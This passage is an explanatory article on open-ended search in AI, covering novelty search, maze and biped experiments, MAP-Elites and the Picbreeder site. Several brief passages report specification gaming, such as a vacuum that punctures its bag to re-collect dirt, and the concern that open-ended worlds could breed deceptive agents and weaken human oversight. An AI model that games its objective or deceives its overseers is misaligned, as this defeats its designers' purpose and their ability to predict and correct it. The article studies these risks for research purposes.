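# Open-ended search without explicit objectives compared with objective-driven design in AI

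## What searching without a goal means

In open-ended search, an artificial intelligence program keeps producing new and varied results without a fixed target. In most machine learning, by contrast, engineers define a measure of the outcome they want, and a program adjusts itself until it scores well. Open-ended search is inspired by biological evolution, which produced photosynthesis, flight and human brains without anyone specifying them. Researchers have tried to start a similar process in computers since the late 1940s, when John von Neumann began working out how a machine could build copies of itself. The approach has recently spread to systems that run on large language models.

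Here, "search" means that a program explores a space of possible candidates, such as every image of a certain size or every setting of a neural network's connections. The space is far too large to try out in full, so the program needs a rule for where to look next. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman extend this idea to human work. They describe painting a masterpiece as finding it among all possible images, and the objective as the one possibility we want.

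### Evolutionary search

Much open-ended search grew out of evolutionary algorithms, which ordinarily do have a goal. Suppose an engineer wants a neural network that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk. The program starts with about a hundred networks with random connection strengths, and nearly all of them make the robot fall over at once. It scores each network, perhaps by how far the robot walks before falling. It then discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and tests the new networks the same way. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes the loop similarly and adds that more advanced versions also let mutations change the number and arrangement of neurons.

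The random changes supply variation and the culling supplies selection, but neither specifies walking. The engineer specifies the goal through the score, which the field calls the fitness function. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) says that this function normally measures progress towards an objective. In biology, "fitness" describes how well organisms of some kind reproduce. Nature has no scoring function, whereas the algorithm uses a score to determine which candidates reproduce at all.

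An engineer can change the selection rule and keep the rest of the loop. Novelty search favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. A minimal criterion lets every candidate above a threshold reproduce, without ranking those that pass. In some digital worlds, programs copy themselves, and the ones that copy badly disappear. The code doesn't describe a desired result in any of these cases.

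### Directed and open-ended search

The terms come from Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. In directed search, a formal objective reflects the desired outcome and the program optimises towards it. In open-ended search, the experimenter sets up the conditions for a creative system, and complexity or intelligence might emerge among its many products. (There is also a formal definition, from Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, which turns on whether an observer finds the results both novel and learnable.)

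Whether a search is open-ended depends neither on whether it uses evolution nor on how ambitious the project is. The walking-robot example is evolutionary and fully directed, while Ecoffet and colleagues count some methods that use gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, as open-ended. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposes algorithms that would generate general artificial intelligence by themselves, and points out that such an algorithm could have a target, such as passing the Turing test, and stop once it reached it. An open-ended algorithm could invent music forever and never produce a general intelligence.

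### Three levels where a goal can sit

"Without a goal" is ambiguous, and Ecoffet and colleagues clarify it by separating three levels. The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter hopes to get, including things few people would think to write down, such as not hurting anyone. The *explicit incentives* are the selection pressure actually in the algorithm. The *agent incentives* are what an agent produced by the search pursues once it can learn for itself.

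In directed search, what the experimenter wants and what the algorithm rewards are nearly the same. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the experimenter applies a more general pressure and guesses that it will produce the hoped-for result among many others. Ecoffet and colleagues liken this to writing the rules of an economy.

Ecoffet and colleagues use natural evolution as an example, analysing it as if its ideal objective had been beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which specifies nothing about intelligence. Evolution still produced human beings, who have incentives of their own. Hunger and sexual desire were good proxies for survival and reproduction in the conditions our ancestors lived in. Contraception later allowed people to act on sexual desire without having children. Hunger has also become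 a less reliable proxy, and they note that in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does.

A search with no stated objective can produce agents that have many objectives. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the theory of reward in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They treat persistence as a threshold that an organism either meets or fails to meet. On their account, even a simple bacterium pursues several goals at once to meet it, including moving along chemical gradients and keeping its temperature and acidity within bounds.

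People disagree about whether evolution optimises anything. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that it optimises inclusive fitness, roughly the spread of an organism's genes through its own offspring and its relatives'. Hamidi and Deacon say that calling adaptation mere fitness optimisation misreads it, and that organisms settle for good enough. The disagreement matters little here, because on either view evolution produced people who want things without containing any description of a mind.

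Whether the drift is good depends partly on who is judging. Ecoffet and colleagues think nearly everything of moral worth, from justice to deep intellectual work, comes from people having transcended evolution's incentives. Much of AI safety research tries to prevent the same kind of divergence. The people who approve of the drift are its products, and a designer who had wanted maximum reproduction would have less reason to be pleased. People who oversee a system, which involves foreseeing, inspecting, correcting and stopping what it does, learn nothing about whether it has goals from finding none in the rule that selected it.

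### Two claims, and who makes them

One claim is that leaving out the explicit objective removes what can be called "human-shaped bias", the features of a solution that come from people's expectations, tastes or examples rather than from the problem. Stanley, Lehman and Clune, who advocate open-ended search, mostly make a different argument, though they are the obvious people to credit with this one.

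The main argument for searching without a goal concerns stepping stones, which are intermediate results that lead to a later one without resembling it. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, imagine an algorithm that rewards fast walking and comes across a precursor to wings. Because the precursor doesn't increase walking speed, the algorithm discards it and never reaches flight. Clune repeats a more extreme example from Stanley and Lehman, in which someone tries to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium scores zero, so the test gives no guidance until something about as clever as a child already exists. A score can also lead the search away from its goal, which the field calls deception. Clune's comparison is the microwave oven, which came out of radar research and which nobody would have arrived at by rewarding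 engineers for heating food a little faster each year. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes the general claim that the more ambitious the objective, the less informative its gradient.

All of that concerns what a search can reach. An objective could be entirely free of human prejudice and still be deceptive, and dropping a deceptive objective may simply help the search find what its designers had in mind, in the form they expected. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley ask whether setting an objective does subtle harm, but the harm named in the title is to evolution and representation.

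Clune comes closest to making the bias claim. He writes that building AI by hand "would be limited by our imagination, scientific understanding, and creativity", and that a system which learns from data need not be constrained by human priors. But he is contrasting parts designed by hand with parts learned by an algorithm, and learning can have an explicit objective. In one of his own results, a system with an explicit goal produced teaching data that no human teacher would have drawn. His group trained a network to generate data that would teach a second network to classify handwritten digits. The data looked alien and unrecognisable, but the second network learned to read real digits from it four times faster than from real training examples.

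Others have argued that objectives carry their designers' biases. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, quotes Thomas Ray, who built Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, in 1991. Ray held that selection that a designer fixes in advance can never be as creative as natural selection, and that freely evolving creatures will find ways of exploiting one another "that we would never think of". *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (2020), a survey of the field, states most plainly that a fitness function may reflect the experimenter's preconceptions about the form of the solution. The same passage warns that evolving programs exploit loopholes in fitness functions, which counts against the bias claim. When a program satisfies the letter of an objective but defeats its purpose (specification gaming), the result surprises the designer even though the score contains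 the designer's preconceptions.

The opposing claim is that removing the objective also removes what makes a system's direction predictable and open to oversight. Ecoffet and colleagues cautiously argue that a designer who influences the products only indirectly has less control over them. Sheth and colleagues argue more firmly that a fixed reward at least gives an observer grounds for expecting high-reward behaviour over low-reward behaviour, and that open-ended systems provide no such grounds. Clune agrees with much of this. He expects less control over the values of an AI that an open-ended algorithm generates, and he worries that a competitive simulated world could breed violence and deception because those traits help agents survive. Stanley and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest it may be easier to work out which environments encourage good values than to define good values mathematically.

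The two claims are compatible. If designers' expectations don't shape the result, their forecasts of it will probably be poor too. Both claims could also be false for the same system if human choices other than the objective mostly determine the result, which would then be fairly predictable with or without a goal.

### Six places where human choices enter

Removing the objective removes one human decision out of several. At least six places are worth checking in any search:

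1. The objective. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dirt. It might learn to puncture its bag and collect the same dirt for ever.
2. The encoding of candidates, meaning the format in which the program stores and mutates them. Karl Sims evolved famous virtual creatures in the 1990s from a modular genetic description, and Taylor notes that this format naturally leads to duplicated and recursive body parts.
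3. The behaviour measure, which is the designer's choice of the features that count when the program compares two candidates. Clune imagines robots in a simulated San Francisco that earn credit for reaching new locations. They would have to learn stairs, lifts and perhaps lock-picking. Credit for new ways of falling over would produce a different robot.
4. The environment. Taylor credits the beauty of Sims's creatures as much to the simulated physics as to the creatures' own controllers. Clune makes the converse point about limits: no amount of practice in virtual football will produce an agent that writes poetry.
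5. The training data. Recent systems use language models to propose or judge candidates, and Sheth and colleagues say why: the models have absorbed an implicit understanding of human preferences from large-scale data.
6. The choice of which results to keep. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), a person picks whatever looks interesting from a screen of evolved behaviours. The combination found solutions faster than fully automated search did, and simpler ones.

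The boundary between searching with and without a goal is not always clear in practice. *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) presents a platform for evolution with no scalar fitness and no objectives set by the designer. Each genome incurs a length penalty proportional to its length to the power 1.5, so doubling the length multiplies the penalty by about 2.8. A regulator tightens or loosens the constraints to keep 70 to 90 per cent of agents viable, and an archive reintroduces old genotypes when novelty runs low. None of these mechanisms specifies a desired behaviour. But the program also chooses survivors by comparing agents on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and the stability of their interactions, which a sceptic could fairly call three fitness functions.

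Could a designer strip out all six? There is a mathematical reason to doubt that a search with no leanings whatever would find much. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) includes a result about genetic algorithms, a common kind of evolutionary algorithm. Take a space of |Ω| candidates of which |t| count as successes, and an algorithm that, averaged over some set of fitness functions, leans neither towards the successes nor away from them. Then the share of those fitness functions that give it a chance of at least q of success per try is no greater than

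|t| / (q × |Ω|).

With a million candidates, ten successes and a required chance of one in a hundred, the share is at most one in a thousand. Good performance therefore depends on a lucky or well-informed match between the scoring and the target, or on bias in the algorithm itself. "Bias" here means a statistical tilt, which need not come from people. On Earth it came from physics and chemistry. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a search free of human-shaped bias, though the bias in a program is usually written in by a person.

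### What would count as evidence

To show that removing the objective reduces bias, an experimenter would have to change only the objective, keep the encoding, environment, training data and rule for retaining results fixed across many runs, and compare what the runs produce. Sharma's work includes a good example of this kind of control, in an experiment on a different question. Agents in that experiment could deposit a chemical that altered their surroundings. In the control runs, they performed the same action and used the same amount of energy, but the program left the surroundings unchanged, so any difference between the groups had to come from the chemical.

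The effect of removing an objective is hard to isolate, because another selection rule has to replace it. Selecting for novelty also requires a measure of behaviour, so the experimenter changes two things at once. Using the same behavioural features in both arms of the experiment can avoid this. For example, one arm can reward a robot for finishing close to a chosen point, while the other rewards it for finishing far from where earlier robots finished. A third arm with random selection would show how much the encoding and the environment contribute without either reward.

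Comparing success rates tests the stepping-stone argument but does little to measure bias. Measuring variety is not enough either, since a search can produce a thousand variations on one human idea. A better test of bias would be to have the designers write down beforehand what they expect the solutions to look like, or to ask judges who don't know which arm of the experiment a product came from how closely it resembles existing human designs. If the two arms score alike, the objective was not the source of the bias.

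The claim about control needs a separate experiment. Ecoffet and colleagues propose running an open-ended search for a while, splitting it into copies that differ only in their random seeds, and measuring how far the copies diverge.

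## Novelty search in mazes and walking robots

Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), with an experiment that changed little besides the objective. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In some runs they rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, in others for finishing where no earlier robot had finished, and in others at random. Their longer 2011 paper added checks on the method and a second experiment, in which a robot had to walk on two legs.

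### How the algorithm works

Lehman and Stanley built novelty search on NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small neural networks and adds neurons and connections through mutation as the generations pass. A novelty score takes the place of the fitness function, and each new network goes through the same steps:

1. The program lets the network control a robot for a fixed time, which was 400 time steps in the maze.
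2. It records what the robot did as a list of numbers, following the designer's behaviour measure. In the maze they were the two coordinates of the robot's finishing point.
3. It compares the new behaviour with those of the current population and with the archive, a permanent store of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared.
4. It finds the k most similar behaviours and takes the mean distance to them as the novelty score. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15.
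5. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program adds the behaviour to the archive.
6. The networks with the highest scores reproduce, with mutations.

In symbols, the score of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours among the earlier behaviours. Lehman and Stanley call ρ "sparseness", because it is high in regions that few robots have reached.

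The threshold for entering the archive falls by 5 per cent if 2,500 robots in a row fail to qualify, and rises by 20 per cent if more than four out of 2,500 qualify. The archive discourages the search from returning to behaviours it has already found, but it doesn't need to keep a complete record of them. When Lehman and Stanley capped it at 250 entries and overwrote the oldest ones, all 40 runs in their harder maze still succeeded, about as quickly as without the cap.

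The maze exit has no influence on which robots reproduce. The goal is still in the code, though, because the program checks whether each robot has reached the exit and stops the search when one has.

Novelty search has far fewer behaviours to try than there are networks, because a great many networks bring the robot to the same spot and the program treats them as one behaviour. Early robots run into a wall near the start. Once robots have hit all the nearby walls, only a robot that avoids them can end up somewhere new. NEAT also starts with small networks, which can produce only fairly simple behaviour, so simpler behaviours come first. Lehman and Stanley apply the same reasoning to draughts, where a beginner playing a world-class opponent loses every game and gets no guidance from the score. They expect that a program that tries to lose in a new way each time would eventually run out of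 ways to lose.

### Deception in the maze

Lehman and Stanley explain deception with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first have to push them together, which looks like the opposite of progress.

Their mazes have the same structure. In the objective-based runs, each robot scored 300 minus its final straight-line distance from the exit. If the direct route towards the exit ends in a cul-de-sac, with only a wall between the robot and its goal, a robot trapped there scores well because it is close to the exit. The route that gets through leads away from the exit at first, so a robot halfway along it scores worse than the trapped one, and selection removes it. The removed robot was a stepping stone, since a few more mutations might have taken its descendants the rest of the way, while the trapped robot's descendants are still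 blocked by the wall.

Novelty search favors robots that take the long route as long as few others have finished there, and it stops rewarding robots for ending in the cul-de-sac once several have done so.

### Results of the maze experiment

The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that showed the rough direction of the exit. Each run allowed 250,000 evaluations, each of which was one robot's attempt. A robot that finished within five units of the exit counted as a solution. Lehman and Stanley used the same NEAT settings in every arm of the experiment and calculated both scores from the robot's finishing position alone. The medium maze had dead ends near the exit. In the hard maze, a successful search had to pass through regions with much lower objective scores.

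| Test | Novelty search | Fitness-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze: runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze: mean evaluations to a solution | 18,274 | 56,334 | not reported |
| Hard maze: runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze: mean evaluations when solved | 35,109 | not reported | not reported |
| Hard maze with two walls removed: runs solved | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |
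| Walking robot: mean distance over 50 runs | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | not tested |
| Walking robot: best distance | 13.7 m | 6.8 m | not tested |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for approaching the exit worked no better than selecting them at random. (A later passage of the 2011 paper gives fitness-based search four successes instead of three, but this doesn't change the conclusion.) The random selection result rules out the idea that novelty search does better merely by relaxing the pressure to approach the exit. Lehman and Stanley also report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret, a robotics researcher, replicated the maze results in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm.

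These success rates come from mazes that Lehman and Stanley designed to be deceptive. They point out that in a maze without deceptive obstacles, the distance score would lead steadily to the exit. The experiment shows how badly a reasonable-looking objective can fail, but not how often that happens elsewhere. They also say it would be a mistake to conclude that novelty search is "better".

The results give the bias claim much less support. If the objective had been imposing its designers' expectations on the solutions, the solutions should look different without it, but the typical successful robot drove directly through the maze under either method. The networks did differ in size. In the medium maze, they averaged about 25 connections under novelty search and about 67 under fitness-based search. However, a maze is a weak test of the bias claim because it doesn't allow many original solutions.

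### The walking robot

A walking robot can behave in more unexpected ways than a robot in a maze. Lehman and Stanley simulated a pair of legs in three dimensions, with knees that bent backwards like a bird's. The network's only input was whether each foot was touching the ground. The robot had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as possible, and the attempt ended early if it fell.

The objective here is deceptive because a network that swings its legs rhythmically may fall sooner than one that lunges forward, and so score lower on distance. Researchers who evolve walking robots often get around this by building in symmetry or a fixed rhythm, or by making the task easier at the start. Lehman and Stanley left out all such aids because they "impose a priori expectations on the creative evolutionary process". This objection is very close to the bias claim, but it concerns hand-built aids, which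 neither arm of the experiment used.

Novelty search produced longer walks on average than fitness-based search, in which only three of the 50 runs exceeded four metres. Novelty search also produced a rhythmic gait in 80 per cent of its runs, while more than 40 per cent of the fitness-based runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps. Other engineers had been building a steady rhythm in by hand. Without the objective, the search more often produced the kind of walking people expect to see.

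Two features of the design weaken the comparison. The experiment had no condition with random selection. The novelty measure also used more information than the fitness function, as it recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass every second, while the fitness function used only the starting and final positions. Lehman and Stanley reply that adding the intermediate positions to the fitness function would have required someone to say which style of walking is good.

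Another, less obvious problem with the measure is that the program squares each distance from the starting point before it compares robots, to match the fitness function, which is squared too. Robots that stop at 3 and 4 metres are then 7 units apart (16 minus 9), whereas robots that stop at 0 and 1 metre are 1 unit apart. The novelty formula squares these differences again, giving 49 and 1, so a metre gained far from the start earns much more novelty than a metre gained near it. Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search uses no information about the aim of walking far. That is true of the selection rule as they state it, but the arithmetic still favours long walks. They report no runs with unsquared distances, so this experiment can't show how much the squaring helped.

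### How the behaviour measure sets the direction

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Three earlier robots finished at (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0), and k is 2. Candidate A finishes at (1,5) and candidate B at (4,0).

In straight-line distance, A's two nearest neighbours are 5 and about 5.10 away, which gives A a score of about 5.05. B's are 2 and 3 away, so B scores 2.5. A is more novel, so the search moves up the page.

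Suppose the designer records only the first coordinate. A's value is 1, which an earlier robot has already reached, so its nearest distances are 0 and 1 and its score is 0.5. B still scores 2.5, so it is now more novel and the search heads to the right. The choice of measure reversed the ranking, even though the robots did the same things both times and no one stated a goal.

The example also shows that a behaviour's novelty score, unlike its score on a fixed objective, can fall as the archive grows. Under the first measure, suppose A enters the archive and another robot then finishes at (1,5). Its nearest neighbours are 0 and 5 away, so it scores 2.5, half of what A earned for the same behaviour. If that robot also entered the archive, a third robot finishing there would score 0. The incentive to reach a particular place therefore disappears as robots reach it, while the search continues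 to reward robots for differing in the ways the designer chose to record.

Lehman and Stanley acknowledge in both papers that defining the novelty measure "biases the search in a fundamentally different way than the fitness function". They chose finishing position as the measure because the aim in the maze was to reach a certain place. Their knowledge of the goal thus shaped the measure, even though the measure did not use the goal's location.

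Lehman and Stanley went on to test other measures in the hard maze, with 40 runs for each:

- They recorded the robot's position up to 200 times along its path, which turned two numbers into 400. Performance did not fall significantly.
- They laid grids over the maze and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. Of 24 grids, only the two coarsest slowed the search noticeably. The worst had 16 squares and needed 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as the original measure.
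- They used the fitness score itself as the behaviour measure, so that two robots counted as alike whenever they finished equally far from the exit. The success rate fell to 11 runs in 40.

The last measure failed because it did not distinguish the robot in the cul-de-sac from a robot on the long route when both were the same distance from the exit. A measure can therefore be quite coarse, as long as it distinguishes the important stepping stones. All of these measures record where the robot was, but Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, describe one that records the direction the robot faces at the end. A robot can then produce every possible behaviour by turning on the spot, so the search does not reward exploring the maze.

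Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) make the most developed criticism of the measure in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*. They argue that a designer has to know beforehand which features of behaviour affect fitness. Designing an objective usually requires more knowledge, because the designer also has to know how those features affect fitness. For example, someone might know that a robot's position matters in a maze without knowing which positions lead to the exit.

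Kistemaker and Whiteson also try to define a good measure exactly. Lehman and Stanley had said that novelty search is feasible because many networks produce the same behaviour. Kistemaker and Whiteson object that the networks sharing a behaviour must also be similar in their prospects. Otherwise the program will pass over a promising network because it happens to behave like an unpromising one. They describe a candidate's prospects with the *descendant fitness probability*, which is the chance that a candidate x will have a descendant with fitness f after K generations of mutation:

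D(x, f, K) is the sum, over every candidate y with fitness f, of the probability that x turns into y in K generations.

Kistemaker and Whiteson give an example with 16 candidates in a four-by-four grid, where the best is in the top right corner. Mutation moves a candidate to a neighbouring square or leaves it in place. The candidates in the top left and bottom right corners have identical prospects, because the grid is symmetrical about the diagonal through the top right corner. A measure that distinguishes them makes the search explore both for no benefit, so merging candidates with the same prospects should make the search more efficient. Merging candidates with different prospects loses information, and should help only when their prospects are close and their behaviours previously counted as dissimilar. Kistemaker and Whiteson report substantial support for both predictions from experiments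 in an artificial domain and in deceptive mazes, including those of Lehman and Stanley.

They don't offer this as a design tool. The calculation is intractable for any real problem, and anyone who could complete it would already know every candidate's fitness and have nothing left to search for. The definition still poses a problem for the bias claim because it includes the objective. Whether a behaviour measure is good depends on what the designer ultimately wants, so choosing a good one puts some of that knowledge back into the system.

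### What novelty search converges to

In *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, Doncieux and colleagues (2019) model the algorithm's long-run behaviour. They argue that in the limit it acts like uniform random search in the behaviour space, meaning that every reachable behaviour becomes about equally likely. This is hard to achieve because the program can only alter networks, and random changes to networks produce a very uneven spread of behaviours, as the 36 failures of random selection in the hard maze suggest. Doncieux and colleagues reason that even coverage keeps the average time to a solution as low as possible wherever the solution lies, which makes it a sensible aim when the location is unknown.

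This supports the bias claim only relative to a chosen measure, because a search that is uniform under one measure can favour some results under another. Suppose a robot explores a circular room with a radius of 10 metres. If the designer records the robot's position on the floor plan, uniform coverage puts a quarter of the finishing points within 5 metres of the centre, because that inner circle has a quarter of the area. If the designer records distance from the centre and compass direction as two separate features, uniform coverage puts half of the finishing points there.

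The result is partly good news for oversight. An overseer who knows the measure and the maze can predict that robots will eventually finish more or less everywhere they can reach. The fitness-based runs were harder to predict, since their robots piled up in whichever dead end they met. However, the prediction applies to the whole collection of robots and does little to explain how any one network works. It also covers every reachable place, including any that the overseer would prefer robots to avoid.

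Novelty search can also select for properties that its rule doesn't reward, such as being easy to change. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues studied this property, called evolvability, and measured it by how much of the behaviour space a network's mutated offspring cover, and how evenly. They ran two versions of novelty search for 1,000 generations on a toy problem, a version of the hard maze and a robotic arm that pushes a ball. They compared these with random selection, fitness-based selection and a method that rewards distance from the explored area. Evolvability rose under novelty search and stayed high even after the robots had reached the limits of the behaviour space. The researchers suggest this happens because the least crowded region keeps shifting, so lineages that can move around quickly keep being selected.

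### Large spaces without walls

Novelty search succeeded in Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment partly because of the maze's outer walls. When they removed two of these walls, a robot could leave the maze and wander over empty ground. It could then reach endless new finishing points by setting off at slightly different angles, without learning anything about walls or corridors. The space of behaviours became much larger, but hardly any of the additional behaviours led to the exit. Novelty search solved the enclosed maze in 39 of 40 runs and the open one in 5 of 100.

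*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* concludes that, in general, novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains", which is one reason it has a person guide the search. Lehman and Stanley expect similar trouble with pattern classification. Nothing limits how a program can label pictures in the way that physics limits what a pair of legs can do.

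This is a problem for novelty search, but fitness-based search did no better. It solved the open maze in two of 100 runs, compared with five for novelty search, and the difference is not statistically significant. The walls of the enclosed maze had helped novelty search by restricting where the robot could go. Removing the objective made success depend more heavily on the environment, which people also design.

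### Minimal criteria

Lehman and Stanley addressed the problem of large spaces with minimal criteria novelty search. As Kistemaker and Whiteson summarise it, the program sets a candidate's novelty to zero if it fails a basic test of performance. Candidates that pass compete on novelty as before. In the open maze, for example, a designer might require robots to finish inside the original boundary, so that those finishing in the empty ground outside would score no novelty.

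The idea comes from biology. Every organism must reproduce to continue its line, but organisms do so in vastly different ways. Lehman and Stanley suggest that natural evolution can be seen partly as a search for new ways to meet this requirement.

A minimal criterion does not rank the candidates that pass, so the search does not favour a robot two metres from the exit over one ten metres away, and the criterion can't draw robots into the cul-de-sac. But it brings a human requirement back into selection, and Kistemaker and Whiteson describe its benefit as a use of domain knowledge to shrink the behaviour space. If the criterion is so strict that no early robot passes, they all score zero and the program selects at random. If a necessary stepping stone fails the test, the criterion discards it, just as an objective would have. An overseer can use the criterion to specify what the search must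 not keep, but it will exclude only what the test can detect.

### Learned behaviour measures

Another response is to take the choice of measure away from the designer. Lehman and Stanley point to a universal distance between behaviours, which Faustino Gomez derived from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how briefly an object can be described. This distance does not depend on anyone's idea of which features matter. Their own test of novelty search with fitness as the measure is a cruder version of this approach, since a designer who already has an objective has no new decision to make. It beat fitness-based search but did far worse than novelty search with finishing position as the measure.

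Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues mention more recent methods that construct the behaviour space automatically, but add that the space has to make sense for the robot's task however it is made. A learned measure could pick up the robot's final orientation as easily as its position, because both vary a lot between robots, and somebody would have to notice that orientation is useless here. Learning the measure can remove a designer's specific assumptions about behaviour, but the designer still chooses the data the system learns from and judges the result. Learned features may also be harder for an overseer to understand than "finishing position".

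### Quality-diversity search

Novelty search applies no pressure to improve a solution once it has found one. Two robots that finish in the same place count as behaving the same way, even if one reaches the exit quickly and the other barely reaches it. Slides from a 2019 tutorial at ICML, a machine-learning conference, raise the same concern about the missing pressure to achieve, which they describe as also a key force in biological and technological evolution. Lehman and Stanley report that in Mouret's replication of the maze experiment, novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones.

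Simply adding the two scores together can disappoint, however. Tsompanas, Bull and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty Search Employed into the Development of Cancer Treatment Simulations*, tried it on a simulated drug delivery system, in which particles carry a drug to a tumour. Six numbers described each design, and the objective was to leave as few cancer cells as possible after three simulated days. The behaviour measure was the average final position of the particles. The combined score was

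(remaining cancer cells / 1400) − (novelty / s),

where lower is better and a larger s gives novelty less weight. Tsompanas and colleagues tested five values of s from three different starting populations. With moderate or low weight on novelty, the combination was ahead of an ordinary genetic algorithm up to the fourth generation. By the tenth generation the ordinary algorithm had the better designs. With the heaviest weight on novelty, the search never improved on its random starting population. Populations of 20 and only ten generations make this a small experiment, and it says nothing about novelty search without an objective. The measure may also have been a poor fit, since particles could come to rest around the same point and kill very different numbers of cells. Tsompanas and colleagues remark that the right behaviour space isn't obvious in advance for every problem.

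Quality-diversity search combines the two pressures differently, by letting candidates compete on quality only with others that behave similarly. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume* describes two main algorithms. Novelty search with local competition groups each candidate with its neighbours in behaviour space, then ranks candidates both on how sparse their region is and on how well they perform. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, instead uses a fixed grid of cells, which the designer creates by choosing a few features of behaviour and dividing each into intervals. The program repeatedly picks a stored candidate at random, mutates it and tests the result. It stores the new candidate in the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or if the candidate scores higher than the current occupant.

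Suppose someone applied MAP-Elites to the walking robot, with a grid based on the number of steps per second and the height of the body. A low, shuffling robot that covers two metres would survive beside a tall one that covers ten, because they occupy different cells. Its descendants might later move into a better cell, so the grid keeps stepping stones that selection on distance alone would discard. But if two robots had the same step rate and height, the program would keep only the one that went further, even if one limped and the other didn't.

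MAP-Elites therefore has an explicit objective within each cell, and a human chooses the features that separate the cells. This addresses well the complaint that novelty search produces variety without quality, but it doesn't address the complaint about human bias. Unlike the other methods, MAP-Elites also gives an overseer a table with one entry for each kind of robot found so far and visible gaps where the search has found nothing. The table covers only the features that the designer chose to include, so the limping robot would not appear as a gap.

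## Picbreeder, where people and then models evolved pictures without a target

In novelty search, a designer decides in advance which differences in behaviour count. Picbreeder, a website that Kenneth Stanley and his students built at the University of Central Florida, left that decision to its visitors. From 2008 until about 2016, people bred pictures there by picking the ones they liked and looking at the offspring. The site set no target. Researchers have since used its records to test how an objective affects a search, and in 2026 a group rebuilt the site and had AI models pick the pictures.

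### How the site worked

A small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network draws each picture. The program gives the network a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and the network returns the pixel's brightness, plus its hue and saturation in colour pictures. Repeating this for every pixel produces the whole picture, so each network draws only one picture.

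The neurons apply simple mathematical functions, such as sine waves and the bell-shaped Gaussian curve. A Gaussian has the same value at x and −x, so a neuron that applies one to the horizontal coordinate produces a pattern whose left half mirrors its right. A sine wave produces repeating stripes. Feeding one function's output into another gives more elaborate patterns that keep some of this symmetry and repetition.

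A visitor who started from scratch saw 15 pictures from random networks, most of them simple blobs and gradients, and chose one or more as parents. The program then used NEAT, the algorithm behind Lehman and Stanley's maze robots, to make 15 mutated offspring. As the networks grew, the pictures could become more intricate. A visitor who was happy with a picture could publish it to a shared archive, where anyone else could continue breeding from it.

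Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) explain in *Picbreeder* that people usually tire of this sort of breeding after 10 to 20 generations, often before anything notable appears. Some earlier systems had pooled the votes of many users, which tends to produce compromises that satisfy nobody. On Picbreeder, each person instead followed their own branch and could get past the usual limit by starting where someone else had stopped.

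By 2011 users had published more than 7,000 pictures from over 140,000 generations of breeding. Secretan and colleagues also say that the site had received almost 90,000 visits and that most visitors showed little interest in evolving anything. Stanley writes in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that after seven years the site had just over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 pictures. The archive therefore reflects the taste of a fairly small group of enthusiasts.

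### From a face to a car

Stanley bred the site's best-known car himself. According to Quanta Magazine, he started from a picture on the site that looked like an alien's face. By chance the round eyes moved lower until they looked like wheels, and he kept breeding until he had a sports car. If he had wanted a car from the start, he would have had no reason to pick the face. He then looked up the ancestry of other interesting pictures and found that nearly all had come from pictures that looked completely different.

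*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces a picture of a car through its published ancestors, which looked like a face, then an eye, then a frog. A frog with bulging eyes seems a plausible stepping stone to a car with round wheels only to someone who already knows that the result was a car.

A picture of a skull took 74 generations to evolve, and earlier pictures in its lineage resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th generations, well before any picture looked like a skull, and the later pictures inherited it.

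Having a goal seems to have made Picbreeder frustrating to use. Woolley and Stanley report that people who set out to evolve a flower or a butterfly usually failed, while newcomers with no particular expectation often found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations. The comparison isn't quite fair, because finding an image you like is much easier than evolving a specific object.

### Finished pictures as targets

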